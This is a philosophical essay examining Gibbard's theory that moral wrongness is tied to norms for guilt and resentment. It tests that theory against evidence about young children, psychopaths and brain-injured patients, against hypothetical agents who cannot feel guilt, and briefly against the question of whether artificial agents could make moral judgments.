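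Nichols tested this idea on adults with a disgusting breach of etiquette, in which a dinner guest snorts and spits into his napkin. As he expected, people treated it as rather more like a moral transgression than an ordinary lapse in manners. However, May reports that Edward Royzman and colleagues failed to replicate the link between this response and people's sensitivity to disgust in a larger sample, when they measured that sensitivity two weeks before asking for moral judgments. This weakens Nichols's own theory, but his argument against Gibbard depends only on the gap between the two ages.

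### How early do children have guilt?

Children seem to feel guilt well before they can explain it. *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* (Nikolić and Hepach, 2026) reviews an experiment in which two- and three-year-olds either believed they had accidentally broken someone's block tower or saw an adult break it. The three-year-olds did more to repair the tower when they thought they had broken it themselves, but the two-year-olds did not. If the children had only felt sorry for the owner, they should have helped equally in both cases. In other studies, 18-month-olds tried to mend a toy they seemed to have broken, though they may have done so out of sympathy.

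This evidence, which comes almost entirely from children in Western countries, suggests that guilt emerges at about the age when children begin to tell moral rules from conventions. If so, young children are not a counterexample to the capacity prediction. But Nichols can accept this, because someone can have a feeling without having an idea of it, as when a baby is frightened before it has any notion of fear.

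It is harder to say when children acquire the concept. Researchers often ask children how a wrongdoer feels. According to *The Role of Social Value Orientation in Chinese Adolescents’ Moral Emotion Attribution*, most children of four or five expect him to be happy, and they don't expect him to feel bad until they are seven or eight. *When Being Bad Feels Good* puts the change a year earlier. But these children are predicting what the wrongdoer will feel, whereas Gibbard's formula is about what it would be apt for him to feel. An adult may also expect a successful thief to be delighted, and yet think he ought not to be. According to the study of Chinese adolescents, such answers also occur after childhood.

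An experiment by Amrisha Vaish, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello (2011) comes closer to the evidence Gibbard needs. Children watched two people damage someone's belongings, and only one of them seemed to feel guilty. Five-year-olds thought the victim would be angrier with the one who showed no guilt. They also thought that person was meaner, and gave more to the other when they had something to share. Four-year-olds drew such conclusions from an apology, but not from a display of guilt alone. So at five, and perhaps at four, children seem to understand that guilt appeases anger, the connection Gibbard uses to identify guilt. That reduces Nichols's gap from about four years to one or two.

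Children may also acquire the anger half of the 1990 formula earlier. Harris's five-year-olds understood anger, and Smetana's children, some of them under three, already had views on which acts deserve more punishment. Mill defined wrongness in terms of deserving punishment, and thinking that someone deserves punishment is close to thinking that anger at him is apt.

### Do young children mean "wrong"?

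A defender of Gibbard can also question whether three-year-olds judge acts wrong in the full sense. Nichols reports in *Sentiment, intention, and disagreement* that D'Arms thinks children lack moral concepts, although they can use some moral language. There are reasons to take this view seriously besides the fact that it would protect Gibbard's theory from the evidence against it.

Young children often judge an act by the damage it does, and only later come to judge it by what the agent meant to do. Some psychologists think this shift happens only because children get better at understanding other minds. But Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) found that between the ages of four and eight, children began to consider intention in judging how naughty someone was before they considered it in judging how much punishment he deserved. They concluded that children's moral concepts themselves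 reorganize. If a child blames a boy who trips and breaks five cups more than a boy who smashes one on purpose, she has not fully grasped what Gibbard means by blameworthy.

Turiel's task also fails to distinguish wrong acts from foolish ones. A child may understand that she needs a coat in the snow whatever the teacher says, but this norm isn't moral, even though it doesn't depend on authority. Smetana's question about punishment distinguishes the two better than the questions about teachers and rules do.

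Adults don't always give the standard pattern of answers either. May describes a study by the philosopher Daniel Kelly and colleagues in which most participants thought physically abusing soldiers in training was very bad only if government policy prohibited it. They apparently regarded the rule as moral even though it depended on authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, philosophers had already argued for decades about which features make a judgment moral, without coming close to agreement. So when Nichols credits a child with moral judgment because she passes the task, he relies on a criterion that Gibbard has no particular reason to accept.

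Nichols does have an answer. According to Reichlin, in *The Neosentimentalist Argument Against Moral Rationalism*, he notes that children's judgments resemble those of adults in many ways, and that much of adult moral life depends on the same mechanisms. When a three-year-old and her father both say that it is wrong to hit the baby, they seem to agree. If Gibbard says that she means something less than her father does, he has to explain what they agree about. He can say that both accept a norm against hitting and a norm that permits anger at people who hit, and that the father also accepts a norm for guilt. This seems a fair description of learning a concept gradually, but it means that not every sincere use of "wrong" fits the formula. (The studies leave Gibbard's later definition untested, because none of them asked whether children understand the feeling that one "just can't" do something.)

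### Psychopathic offenders

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that psychologists usually diagnose with Robert Hare's checklist. A high score reflects a history of reckless or antisocial behaviour as well as traits such as callousness, grandiosity and a lack of remorse and guilt. Psychopaths typically know the word "guilt" and can say what other people feel guilty about, so they have at least an outsider's concept of it. They are therefore mainly a test of the capacity prediction.

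In the best-known study, James Blair (1995) gave Turiel's task to ten psychopaths and ten non-psychopaths, all held in secure institutions in Britain. Eggers (2022) reports in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* that the non-psychopaths distinguished moral from conventional transgressions in how permissible and serious they were and whether they depended on authority. The psychopaths made no significant distinction on any of the three. They also referred less to the victim's welfare when explaining their answers.

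Many philosophers concluded that psychopaths can't make moral judgments. But with ten people in a group, a real distinction could easily fail to reach statistical significance. In a second study by Blair and colleagues, psychopaths did distinguish the two kinds of transgression by seriousness, though still not by permissibility or authority. Blair had expected psychopaths to treat hitting like wearing pyjamas to school, but they treated wearing pyjamas like hitting, and said it would be wrong even if nobody had forbidden it. May mentions the possibility that the inmates condemned everything to show that they knew right from wrong.

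Eyal Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) tried to remove that motive. They tested 109 offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy and told them that people in the community regarded only half of the listed acts as moral violations. An offender who condemned everything would therefore get half wrong. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts.

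This is better evidence than Blair's, but it doesn't settle the capacity prediction. Aharoni and colleagues also looked at parts of the checklist separately, and found that offenders with greater emotional deficits sorted the acts somewhat less accurately, as did those with more antisocial traits. Lack of guilt falls under the emotional part, so that score matters more here than the total.

Other studies use dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. May reports that Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopaths, like other people, tended to object to harming someone directly and personally, such as by pushing him. Andrea Glenn and colleagues studied people outside prison and found no difference in judgments between those with more and fewer psychopathic traits, although the amygdala, a brain area involved in emotion, was less active in those with more. Michael Koenigs and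 colleagues did find a difference in judgments among prison inmates.

In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) combined 23 studies, with more than 4,000 participants in total. They found a correlation of 0.16 between psychopathy and unusual decisions in moral dilemmas, and one of 0.10 between psychopathy and poorer moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy accounts for about one to three per cent of the variation in people's answers. If making moral judgments at all required a capacity for guilt, we would expect a much larger difference, unless the people who lack it are very good at imitating everyone else.

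### Judging or quoting

Reichlin thinks that psychopaths imitate moral judgment by using moral words in what philosophers call an "inverted commas" sense. On this view, when they call an act wrong, they mean only that other people call it wrong, just as an atheist may say that a cake is not kosher without accepting any dietary law. Reichlin attributes this to their lack of the concern for others that makes moral violations seem serious.

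The study by Aharoni and colleagues can't settle whether people who lack guilt still make moral judgments. They told offenders how many of the acts the community considered moral violations, which removed the incentive to condemn everything. But an offender who knows the community's opinions should do well at this task just by repeating them.

Eggers argues that the inverted-commas reading is either incoherent or circular. The evidence for it is that psychopaths give unusual answers to questions such as whether it would be wrong to interrupt someone even if the teacher allowed it. If an ordinary person says that it would, we take this as a moral judgment. So when a psychopath says the same, we need a reason to treat the answer differently, and we can't just say that psychopaths don't make moral judgments, because the evidence was supposed to show that.

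This is a good argument against using the answers alone. But someone who thinks that psychopaths are quoting can point to other evidence, such as an inmate's interest in seeming reformed or his failure to mention the victim. Eggers is also right that bad behaviour is not enough to show this, since people often do what they believe is wrong. A better test would be whether a psychopath disagrees with the people around him about what is wrong, and defends his opinion when he gains nothing by it. Someone who is only reporting the local opinion has no reason to dispute it.

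Nichols takes psychopaths' moral judgments to be genuine, partly because most people he asked thought so. Reichlin considers this weak support, but it is still some evidence here, because Gibbard wants to explain what ordinary people mean by "wrong". They apparently think a person can recognize that an act is wrong without caring that it is.

Psychopaths do feel some emotions. One burglar Hare interviewed had beaten an old man who surprised him in the house, because the man wouldn't "shut up". Someone so easily annoyed has felt anger, and may well resent being cheated. He lacks only guilt, which is one of the two feelings in the 1990 formula. So even if his moral judgments are genuine, they don't show that someone who felt neither guilt nor resentment could make them.

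### Is guilt found everywhere?

Gibbard accepted in 1990 that guilt might not be universal. On his definition, a society without guilt would have no morality in the narrow sense, even if it had strict norms about what to do and norms for shame and anger. But it would be strange to say that people who shun a murderer don't think he did wrong, just because they expect him to feel ashamed rather than guilty.

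The largest survey suggests that guilt is widespread. Klaus Scherer and Harald Wallbott (1994) asked nearly 3,000 people in 37 countries, most of them students, to describe a time when they had felt each of seven emotions, including guilt. The emotions differed from one another in much the same way everywhere, and the differences between emotions were larger than the differences between countries. But students are among the people most exposed to ideas from elsewhere, and the questionnaire gave them a word for guilt in their own language, which assumes that each language has such a word.

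A study of the Rarámuri, an indigenous people of northern Mexico, avoids both problems. The Rarámuri have a single word for both shame and guilt. In *Emotion Without a Word*, Seger Breugelmans and Ype Poortinga (2006) described to them episodes that people elsewhere associate with either shame or guilt, and asked what they would think, feel and want to do. Their answers differed between the two kinds of episode in largely the same ways as those of students in other countries.

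This is good evidence that people can have guilt without a word for it, which supports the view that the capacity is very common. It is weaker evidence about the concept of guilt, because the Rarámuri could have norms for a broader feeling that includes both shame and guilt, without having norms for guilt in particular. That possibility would not trouble Prinz (2007), who in *Is Morality Innate* counts both shame and guilt among the emotions that can support a moral norm. Gibbard could also accept it if he identifies guilt by the norms that connect it with anger and repair. The broader feeling would then function as guilt whenever it responds to someone's anger and moves the offender to make amends.

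### Losing guilt and never having it

Psychopaths usually have problems besides a lack of guilt. May lists impulsiveness, distractibility and delusions about their own importance, and cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which psychopaths and people with related disorders had trouble recognizing fearful and sad faces. Any of these could distort a person's moral judgment, so even when psychopaths judge badly, we can't be sure that a lack of guilt is the cause.

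Brain injuries might offer a cleaner comparison, because doctors can say when the deficit began. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, often blunts emotion. May cites evidence that such damage in adulthood mainly impairs motivation and leaves moral judgment intact. These cases suggest that people can still judge acts wrong after their moral feelings have become much weaker. But these patients learned what guilt is when they could still feel it normally, and they still know what it is after the injury.

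The results are different when the damage happens very early. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two adults who had suffered it in infancy, and found that they reasoned about social dilemmas in purely self-centred terms. Eggers considers this the strongest evidence that emotion is necessary for moral judgment, but still far from sufficient, because there were only two patients and they also had difficulty planning and learning from consequences. They seemed not to have acquired the ordinary knowledge of social rules that people injured as adults retain. So their case might equally show that certain intellectual abilities are necessary.

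May suggests that emotions are needed for normal moral development but not for mature moral judgment. A small child can't attend to everything or reason at length, and feelings such as compassion and guilt direct her attention to what matters before she can work it out for herself. Once she has learned moral concepts, she can apply them without the feelings. Eggers adds that emotions might be necessary simply because people need them to understand what hurts others. Anyone who thinks moral judgments are ordinary beliefs could accept that.

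Both argue against the view, held by Prinz among others, that moral judgments consist of emotions. Gibbard doesn't hold that view, and May's suggestion fits his account rather well, since a child who has felt guilty about a broken tower has a feeling to attach the concept to when people later tell her that she needn't feel bad about an accident. But if feelings matter only because they help children learn, another way of learning might also work. We can't tell from the two patients injured in infancy whether there is another way, because whatever kept them from feeling guilt may also have kept them from learning in other ways.

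## Can someone who never feels guilt or resentment accept norms for them?

The two patients injured in infancy lacked much besides guilt, and so do most psychopaths. To see what guilt and resentment contribute by themselves, it helps to imagine people who lack only these feelings. Suppose a roofer charges an old woman for replacing slates he never touched. Three of her neighbours hear about it, and each says he did wrong.

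Three hypothetical people feel no guilt or resentment, for different reasons. Ruth is numb after a night flight, but by tomorrow she will be furious. Owen felt both emotions like anybody else until he was forty, when an illness permanently took them away. Vera has never felt either, but she is not a psychopath. She is fond of people, gets frightened and keeps her promises. Gibbard doesn't discuss anyone quite like Owen or Vera, so we have to infer what his theory implies about them from what he says about other people.

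On the 1990 formula, each neighbour has to accept norms that permit the roofer to feel guilty and other people to resent him. Ruth seems to accept them. She will say so to anyone who asks, she won't hire him, and her feelings will match them once she has slept. Her case is a problem for some theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Prinz identifies a moral judgment with the emotion that a person's standing disposition produces. Ruth's disposition is producing no emotion today, so Prinz would have to say that she has a rule against cheating but isn't judging that the roofer broke it.

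John McDowell might also hesitate. The philosopher Michael Smith argues that a depressed person can still believe she ought to do something after losing all desire to do it. McDowell thinks that seeing a situation properly includes being moved by it, so he would have to answer that depression changes how she sees things and leaves her with only a weaker belief. Perhaps it sometimes does, but Ruth may see the roofer exactly as she will tomorrow, and she can weigh any excuse offered for him as carefully as ever.

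Owen no longer feels guilt or resentment and can't expect to feel them later, so his norms have no such feelings of his own to govern. He still says that the roofer deserves resentment, and he can compare the case with others that used to make him angry. When his daughter is angry with a teacher for punishing the whole class, he can tell her whether her anger is justified. His own conduct may suffer, because he used to return borrowed money partly to avoid feeling awful, and now he has to rely on thinking that he ought to.

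Vera says and does much the same as Owen. She too can give advice, take sides and pay her debts, though she learned what to say from other people's quarrels and apologies instead of her own. Like Owen, she has no guilt or resentment to govern. So if someone must govern these feelings to accept norms for them, neither Owen nor Vera accepts any such norms. If that isn't required, only Vera's history could be a reason to deny that she accepts them.

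### Feeling in the norm and feeling in the acceptance

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*, Ayer held that ethical claims express emotions. His view would have trouble accounting for Vera, who may feel some pity for the old woman but has no anger at the roofer to express.

For Gibbard, the norm is about a feeling, but accepting the norm is not itself a feeling. In *Sentimentalism and Moral Motivation*, Sedgwick makes the same distinction for a closely related view, on which moral claims are judgments about what it is fitting to feel, not sentiments or dispositions to have them.

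Someone can have an attitude towards a feeling without having the feeling. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and one of them could become an anaesthetist with firm views about how much pain a patient should have to put up with. But those views are about what doctors should do, and Vera needs views about what people should feel. Grief is a closer comparison. A student who has never lost anyone can think that her friend's grief for a brother makes sense, and that it wouldn't make sense for a man to grieve as long for an umbrella. But the student is able to grieve, and one day she will, so her case is more like Ruth's than Vera's.

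In one of Blackburn's examples, a jaded connoisseur doesn't enjoy a wine but can tell that it may be excellent. Blackburn uses the example to explain how people check their own reactions and doesn't discuss people without guilt, but the connoisseur has lost his appetite for wine much as Owen has lost his resentment. The connoisseur can still taste the wine and lacks only the pleasure, so the comparison fits Owen if he still notices what used to make him angry, such as the roofer's contempt for a customer who couldn't climb up and look. If he stopped noticing such things, he could judge from memory for a while, but his opinions would gradually become outdated.

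The student can expect to grieve one day, and the connoisseur used to enjoy wine, but Vera has never felt guilt and never will. The most useful comparison for her is Gibbard's asparagus example. Gibbard can't stand asparagus, but his wife loves it. He can ask himself how to feel about eating it if he were his wife, with her tastes, and he settles on loving it in that case, even though he will never be her and will never love asparagus with his own tastes.

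In the same way, Vera can permit herself guilt for the hypothetical case of being the roofer, who can feel it. In doing so, she isn't just predicting what he feels. Gibbard demands a change for the case of being someone who enjoys torture, rather than settling on enjoying it. Likewise, if the roofer is delighted with himself, Vera can think that his delight is out of place and that guilt would not be.

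This argument for including Vera is a reconstruction, but every part of it comes from Gibbard. If accepting a norm for a feeling means settling how to feel in circumstances that may not be one's own, and those circumstances include a person's psychological makeup, then Vera's lack of the feeling seems to be one more difference between her circumstances and the roofer's.

### An idle norm?

Gibbard's reply to the philosopher Mark Schroeder also suggests that he would exclude her. In it, he considers someone who says that razoring an article out of a library journal would be wrong. He suggests that perhaps the speaker doesn't genuinely believe this unless the belief guides her towards feeling obligated not to do it. If she didn't see that how she must feel bears on how to feel, she wouldn't understand the "must".

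Gibbard is thinking of people who agree that an act is wrong and then ask "So what?", not of people who can't feel guilt. But we can turn his suggestion into an objection to the claim that Vera accepts norms for guilt and resentment. A norm for feelings is supposed to govern feelings, and in Vera it governs none and never will. So she doesn't accept the norm, even though she is willing to repeat a sentence that states it.

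How serious this is depends on the kind of norm. The 1990 formula mentions only norms that *permit* guilt and resentment, and someone can accept such a norm for years without it producing any feeling. A norm that *forbids* resentment isn't a problem for Vera either, since she complies with it simply by never feeling resentment. She has difficulty only with norms that *require* a feeling, and Gibbard's later definition of wrongness relies on norms of that kind.

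Vera can still use norms for feelings, because other people have the feelings. She tells the old woman that she has every right to be angry, but that shouting at the roofer will only bring a letter from his solicitor. The woman's nephew feels guilty because he didn't check the bill, and Vera tells him that he has nothing to feel guilty about. If Vera accepted norms only for what people should say and do, as a critic could claim, she would have no reason to tell the woman that her anger is warranted, since she thinks acting on it would be foolish.

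This shows that the norm has some effect, but not that it is a norm *for feelings* in the sense that matters to Gibbard, because it still governs only what Vera says and does. A better reply uses his idea of a normative control system, whose states count as acceptance because of what they typically do. Vera has a working system of this kind. When she learns that a spider is harmless and judges her fear unwarranted, the fear usually fades. Her judgment that the roofer's guilt would be apt may well be the same kind of state, even though she has no guilt for it to govern, because a control system is still a control system when one of the things it normally controls is missing.

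Suppose a drug gave Vera the capacity for guilt and resentment for one afternoon. If she then resented the people she had always said it made sense to resent, and calmed down on hearing a good excuse, we would have reason to think she had been disposed all along to let her norms guide her feelings. If her opinions made no difference to whom she resented, we would conclude that she had stated the norms without accepting them. No such drug exists, but the example shows that whether she accepts the norms depends on how they would affect her feelings if she had them. The test is easier to apply to Owen, because he once had these feelings and we know how they responded to his judgments.

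The later definition creates a bigger problem for Vera. Suppose a customer pays her twice by mistake. To think it wrong to keep the money, she has to think she *must* feel obligated not to keep it, but she doesn't feel obligated. Nye's exception for people who wouldn't do the thing anyway doesn't quite cover her, because it still requires them to be disposed to feel obligated if their other motives fail. Gibbard says someone who is convinced she must feel obligated, but doesn't, is in a contradictory state of mind. He compares her to someone who thinks everyone will die some day but that he himself won't.

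That comparison helps Vera's case. A man who exempts himself from death is inconsistent, but he does in some sense believe that everyone will die. Gibbard has moved toward a similar view of Scanlon's patient, who dreads his biopsy result. Gibbard now tends to say that the patient can believe he must call his doctor and still not call, but is then inconsistent. If the same goes for feelings, Vera can believe that keeping the money would be wrong, but whenever it tempts her, her state of mind will contain a conflict she cannot remove.

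Vera may not notice the conflict. Gibbard says that what people think they must feel is a far from reliable guide to what they do feel, but that a mismatch brings on a kind of crisis. A woman who thinks she ought to grieve for her father, and finds that she can't, may be horrified at herself. Vera, though, has never felt obligated and may be quite used to it. Those who would exclude her can fairly ask whether an inconsistency that never troubles her, and that nothing could resolve, still counts as part of accepting a norm.

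### Knowing what guilt is

Gibbard dislikes asparagus, but he likes other foods, so when he settles on loving asparagus, he knows what loving a food is. Vera has never felt guilt about anything. Hume held that our ideas are faint copies of our impressions, and that nobody can form an accurate idea of the taste of pineapple without having tasted it. If guilt is like the taste of pineapple, Vera knows the word "guilt" but lacks the idea, and she can't accept a norm for feeling guilt because she doesn't know what it is.

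People find a similar thought plausible about humour. A man who had never been amused might learn to predict which jokes would make people laugh, but he might not know what anyone meant by calling them funny. Gibbard allows that someone who is far from laughing at a joke can still think it must be funny, because a friend with an admirable sense of humour laughs at it. But that person, unlike the man who has never been amused, has laughed at other jokes.

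McDowell comes close to a general version of this objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that the virtuous person's conceptions are "not so much as possessed" by people whose wills they don't influence in the right way. But he is writing about virtue, and his condition concerns the will. Vera could meet it, since what happened to the old woman moves her to help. To exclude Vera, we would have to add that guilt and resentment in particular are necessary, and McDowell's argument doesn't show that.

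The best reply to the objection depends on what guilt is. If we identify guilt by its role, as the response that placates anger and moves people to make amends, Vera can learn what it is by watching. If guilt is also partly defined by how it feels, there is something about it that she doesn't know. But she can think about it as the feeling other people have when they look down and apologize, much as someone blind from birth can think about red as the colour of ripe tomatoes.

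One of Gibbard's remarks might seem to rule this out. He imagines someone who hears others use the word "must" and thinks it stands for some property they care about, without seeing that it bears on what to do. Gibbard says that this person is missing the point, and that what he means by the word is "parasitic" on what everyone else means. Vera's use of "guilt" is parasitic too, if she relies on other people to have that feeling, but her use of "warranted" is not. She knows what it is for a feeling to be unwarranted, because she has judged her own fear of spiders unwarranted and felt it fade. This difference seems decisive, since most of us rely on doctors to know exactly what arthritis is and can still accept norms about how to treat people who have it. Gibbard's theory requires a person to understand the normative part of a judgment herself, but it doesn't require her to understand the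 psychological part without relying on others.

We can extend the reply to an agent with no feelings at all, though it gets weaker. Such an agent has no fear that fades when it turns out to be unwarranted. But it could still have beliefs that respond to evidence, and Gibbard uses the same notion of warrant for belief as for guilt. So it might learn from its own beliefs what it is for a state of mind to be warranted, and then apply that notion to feelings it knows about only from other people. Whether that is enough depends on how similar warranted belief and warranted guilt are. Gibbard can say what warranted degrees of confidence are good for, but admits that he can't say the same of warranted feelings.

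Vera may grasp the concept but judge badly. She would still be making moral judgments, just as people with poor taste in wine still have opinions about wine. Hume thought that a good critic needs delicate sentiment and practice, and Blackburn adds that without delicacy we miss things that matter to other people. Vera might miss the insult in a remark that would sting anyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Antti Kauppinen thinks that sentiments make things strike us as wrong, but that we can reach moral judgments without them. Perhaps nothing ever strikes Vera as wrong and she has to work it all out, which would make her slow, and unreliable about unfamiliar cases.

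### Regret, shame and contempt

Gilbert Harman describes admirable people who regret their moral mistakes but feel no guilt. They apologize, try to make amends and sincerely promise not to do it again. Vera might behave the same way. But Harman thinks guilt would not be warranted in such people, whereas Vera thinks it would be warranted in her, though she can't feel it. On Gibbard's 1990 formula, this difference matters more than whether anyone feels guilty. Vera can coherently think that something she does is wrong, but Harman's people can't if they agree with him about guilt.

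Mason replies that the regret Harman describes may just be guilt under another name, since it moves people to make amends. If it isn't, Mason argues, Harman overlooks how much of the repair comes from the offender's pain, which shows the victim that he cares. This second point counts against Vera as a member of a community. If she wrongs a friend, she can compensate him and promise to do better, but she can't reassure him by being pained at what she did. Still, this doesn't show that she rejects the norms that entitle him to that reassurance.

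Gunnar Björnsson and Tristram McPherson imagine an alien society whose members apply the word "wrong" to much the same acts as we do and have much the same controversies about it. But they connect the word with shame and contempt instead of guilt and resentment. It seems we could disagree with them about whether, say, breaking a promise is wrong. If so, the objection goes, their word and ours express the same concept, and we can't explain that concept in terms of guilt and resentment.

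Mason doubts that the aliens' word could serve the same purpose as our word "wrong". When we call an act wrong, we imply that the person who did it usually has reason to make amends. Shame makes people want to hide, and perhaps in the long run to improve themselves, while contempt makes others keep their distance. Neither has much to do with amends. Mason adds that we could disagree with the aliens about what to do even if the two words expressed different concepts.

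If we accept Mason's answer on Gibbard's behalf, the aliens don't think cheating wrong in our sense, even though they burn with shame when they cheat someone, because they have no norms for guilt and resentment. Vera does think it wrong, though she feels no such shame. Some people will see this surprising result as a reason to reject the formula, but it looks less odd when we ask what Vera and the aliens would want from the roofer. Vera's view is closer to ours. She thinks that he owes the old woman an apology and her money back, and that the woman has cause to be angry until she gets them. The aliens, if Mason is right about shame and contempt, think that he should be unable to show his face and that decent people should avoid him.

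### Agnes sells the boat

The remaining objection is that Vera only reports which norms other people accept. An example from the philosopher Andy Egan, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, shows what this would mean. Ellen, a Presbyterian, might think only that stealing tends to arouse disapproval in Presbyterians. Someone who isn't a Presbyterian could think the same thing without condemning stealing or having any commitment of his own against it. Egan is criticizing the theory that moral judgments are beliefs about the speaker's attitudes, but his point applies equally to norms for guilt, because someone could know everything about ours without accepting them.

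A person can know about a norm without accepting it in at least two ways. She can *represent* a system of norms well enough to work out what it permits and forbids, or she can *predict* the verdicts of people who live by it. An invented case shows that she can have one of these skills without the other, and can have either without accepting the norms.

In a fishing village, people may resent anyone who sells a boat to an outsider, and the seller has cause for guilt. According to some old parish papers, sales that pay a dead man's debts are an exception. Agnes sells her late husband's boat to an outsider to pay his debts.

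Clara, a historian from the city, has read the papers and reconstructed the whole code. She concludes that under the code nobody has cause to resent Agnes. Clara herself thinks people may sell their boats to anyone they like.

Joe runs the pub. He has never heard of the exception and couldn't state the code, but he has listened to forty years of quarrels. He correctly predicts that everyone will be furious, because it was a good boat and nobody ever liked Agnes, though he doesn't care either way.

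Tom fishes and lives by the code. At first he is as angry as the rest. Then Clara tells him about the exception, and he remembers that his grandmother sold a boat to clear a debt and nobody held it against her. He decides he has no cause to resent Agnes, says so in the pub, and tries to get over his anger.

Clara and Tom both say that Agnes did nothing wrong by the code, so we can't tell from their words which of them accepts it. We learn more by asking what would make each of them take it back. If Clara found that a clerk had invented the exception, she would simply correct her notes. Joe would admit a mistake if the village forgave Agnes after all. Tom could learn that the exception was forged and that all his neighbours still resented Agnes, and go on thinking that they had no reason to. He might say that the code ought to have such an exception even if it doesn't. The papers settle the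 question for Clara and the neighbours settle it for Joe, but neither settles it for Tom, because he is deciding how to feel about Agnes rather than finding out what someone else thinks.

Suppose that Vera lives in the village. She could be like Clara or Joe, and then the objection would be correct. But she could also hold out against both the papers and the neighbours, and go on buying eggs from Agnes when nobody else will. She might withdraw her defence of Agnes if someone showed her that she had condemned a cousin for the same thing. In that case, she isn't reporting the village's norms any more than Tom is. She can't try to get over anger, as Tom does. But if Tom tried and failed, we wouldn't conclude that he had been reporting the village's norms all along.

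The same issue arises for artificial moral judgment. Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, compare a machine that simulates human moral judgment to a weather forecasting model, which predicts likely outputs from given inputs and could also issue warnings such as "do not go outside!" A machine that only predicts moral judgments is in Joe's position, even if it phrases its predictions as commands. They also point out that on some theories a moral judgment has to bring motivation with it, so a machine built on such a theory would need motives as well as the ability to tell right from wrong. (They mention Gibbard's theory but set it aside for simplicity.) Vera meets that condition despite her lack of guilt, since she acts on her judgments.

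*The heart of an AI* assumes that present AI can't make appropriate moral judgments because it has no capacity for moral emotions such as sympathy. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) proposes that an AI system would have an ethics of its own if it could work out which moral principles to follow, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. This threshold doesn't mention feelings, and Lu leaves open whether full moral agency or responsibility would require more. Vera has all three abilities, which are close to what distinguishes Tom from Clara and Joe.

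For Gibbard, though, an agent could have these abilities and still have no opinions about right and wrong in the narrow sense, if all its principles were about what to do. In the Tanner Lectures, he says that any being that reasons about what to do answers, at least implicitly, questions about what it ought to do. He attributes specifically moral claims to beings "with our own psychic makeup", but he doesn't say that only they could make such claims, and Vera seems to be someone else who could. Her judgment about Agnes is moral because it concerns whether the neighbours have cause for resentment. If she had concluded only that Agnes was sensible to sell and that the neighbours would be sensible to leave her alone, she would not yet have judged whether Agnes did wrong.

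## Would an affectless agent's norms be only about human feelings?

Everyone Vera has judged so far can have the feelings she judges apt. The roofer can feel guilty, and Agnes's neighbours can resent her or get over it. So perhaps Vera has norms for feelings only because other people have those feelings. Vera is human, but the same worry applies to a nonhuman agent, whose norms for guilt and resentment might be only about human feelings. We can test this by supposing that Vera herself does something wrong.

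### A secret told twice

Leila tells a colleague in confidence that she is pregnant. The colleague repeats it at lunch, just to have something interesting to say. Leila's manager hears about it and gives her project to somebody else. In one version the colleague is Hugh, who has ordinary feelings, and in the other it is Vera. Both promised to keep quiet, knew how the news could harm Leila, and could easily have talked about something else.

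On the 1990 formula, telling was wrong if it is apt for the person who told to feel guilt and for others to feel resentment. The table shows who would have these feelings.

| | Feelings of people who can have them | Feelings Vera would need to have |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh tells | Hugh's guilt; Leila's and the other colleagues' resentment of Hugh | Vera's resentment of Hugh |
| Vera tells | Leila's and the other colleagues' resentment of Vera | Vera's guilt |

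If Hugh tells, the left-hand column contains everything the formula requires. Vera won't resent him, but the formula requires only that norms permit her to. If Vera tells, the column contains only the resentment. The formula also requires Vera's guilt for her own act, and she will never feel any.

If norms for feelings cover only people who can have them, Vera did nothing wrong, although she betrayed Leila exactly as Hugh did. She could condemn anyone except herself, and nobody else could condemn her either. Gibbard's later definition makes this worse because it mentions only the feeling of obligation, which belongs to the person deciding what to do. Hugh must feel obligated not to tell, but in Vera's case no human feeling would satisfy any part of the definition.

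### The precise situation in both directions

Gibbard's slogan about putting oneself in another person's "precise situation" works well when Vera judges Hugh, because he can feel the guilt that she permits herself to feel in the hypothetical case where she is him.

It works less well when Hugh judges Vera. He has to ask how to feel if he were Vera and had just told the secret. Her exact situation includes her mental makeup, which rules out guilt, so Hugh would be permitting himself to feel guilt in a case where he couldn't. If he ignores her mental makeup, he can easily imagine feeling guilty, but then he is imagining someone like himself with Vera's job. Vera has the same problem when she judges her own act, because she is already unable to feel guilt.

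Gibbard lets his wife's tastes settle how to feel about asparagus if he were her, but he doesn't let a torturer's tastes settle how to feel about torture. Guilt seems more like the torture case, since Hugh wouldn't say that a colleague has no cause for guilt just because the colleague is callous. But we can imagine a torturer coming to feel horror at what he enjoys, whereas nothing Vera could learn would make her feel guilty.

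### Can a feeling be apt for someone who can't have it?

Inability usually matters to whether someone ought to do something. If a man has lost his voice, it makes no sense to say that he ought to shout a warning. The natural explanation is that a person deliberates about what to choose, and he can't choose to shout. This explanation doesn't carry over to feelings, because nobody chooses them. Hugh can't simply decide to feel guilty any more than Vera can, so if being unable to choose guilt made it inapt for Vera, it would be inapt for Hugh too.

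Belief is a better comparison. A mother may be unable to believe that her son committed a robbery, even though overwhelming evidence warrants the belief. Nye similarly holds that what a person has reason to do depends on which motives it would be fitting for her to have, "whether she has them or not". But these comparisons don't settle Vera's case, because the mother has many other beliefs that respond to evidence, and someone who lacks a motive today may acquire it tomorrow. The security camera that filmed the robbery has no beliefs at all, and it would be odd to say that it has warrant for believing the son guilty.

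Vera is more like the mother than the camera. Guilt over telling the secret is warranted because the person promised to keep it, knew that it mattered, and gave it away for no good reason. All of this is true of Vera. She also has other feelings, such as her fear of spiders, that respond to her judgments about what is warranted. An agent with no feelings at all would be closer to the camera in that respect, but still very different from it if the agent made promises and understood what breaking them did to people.

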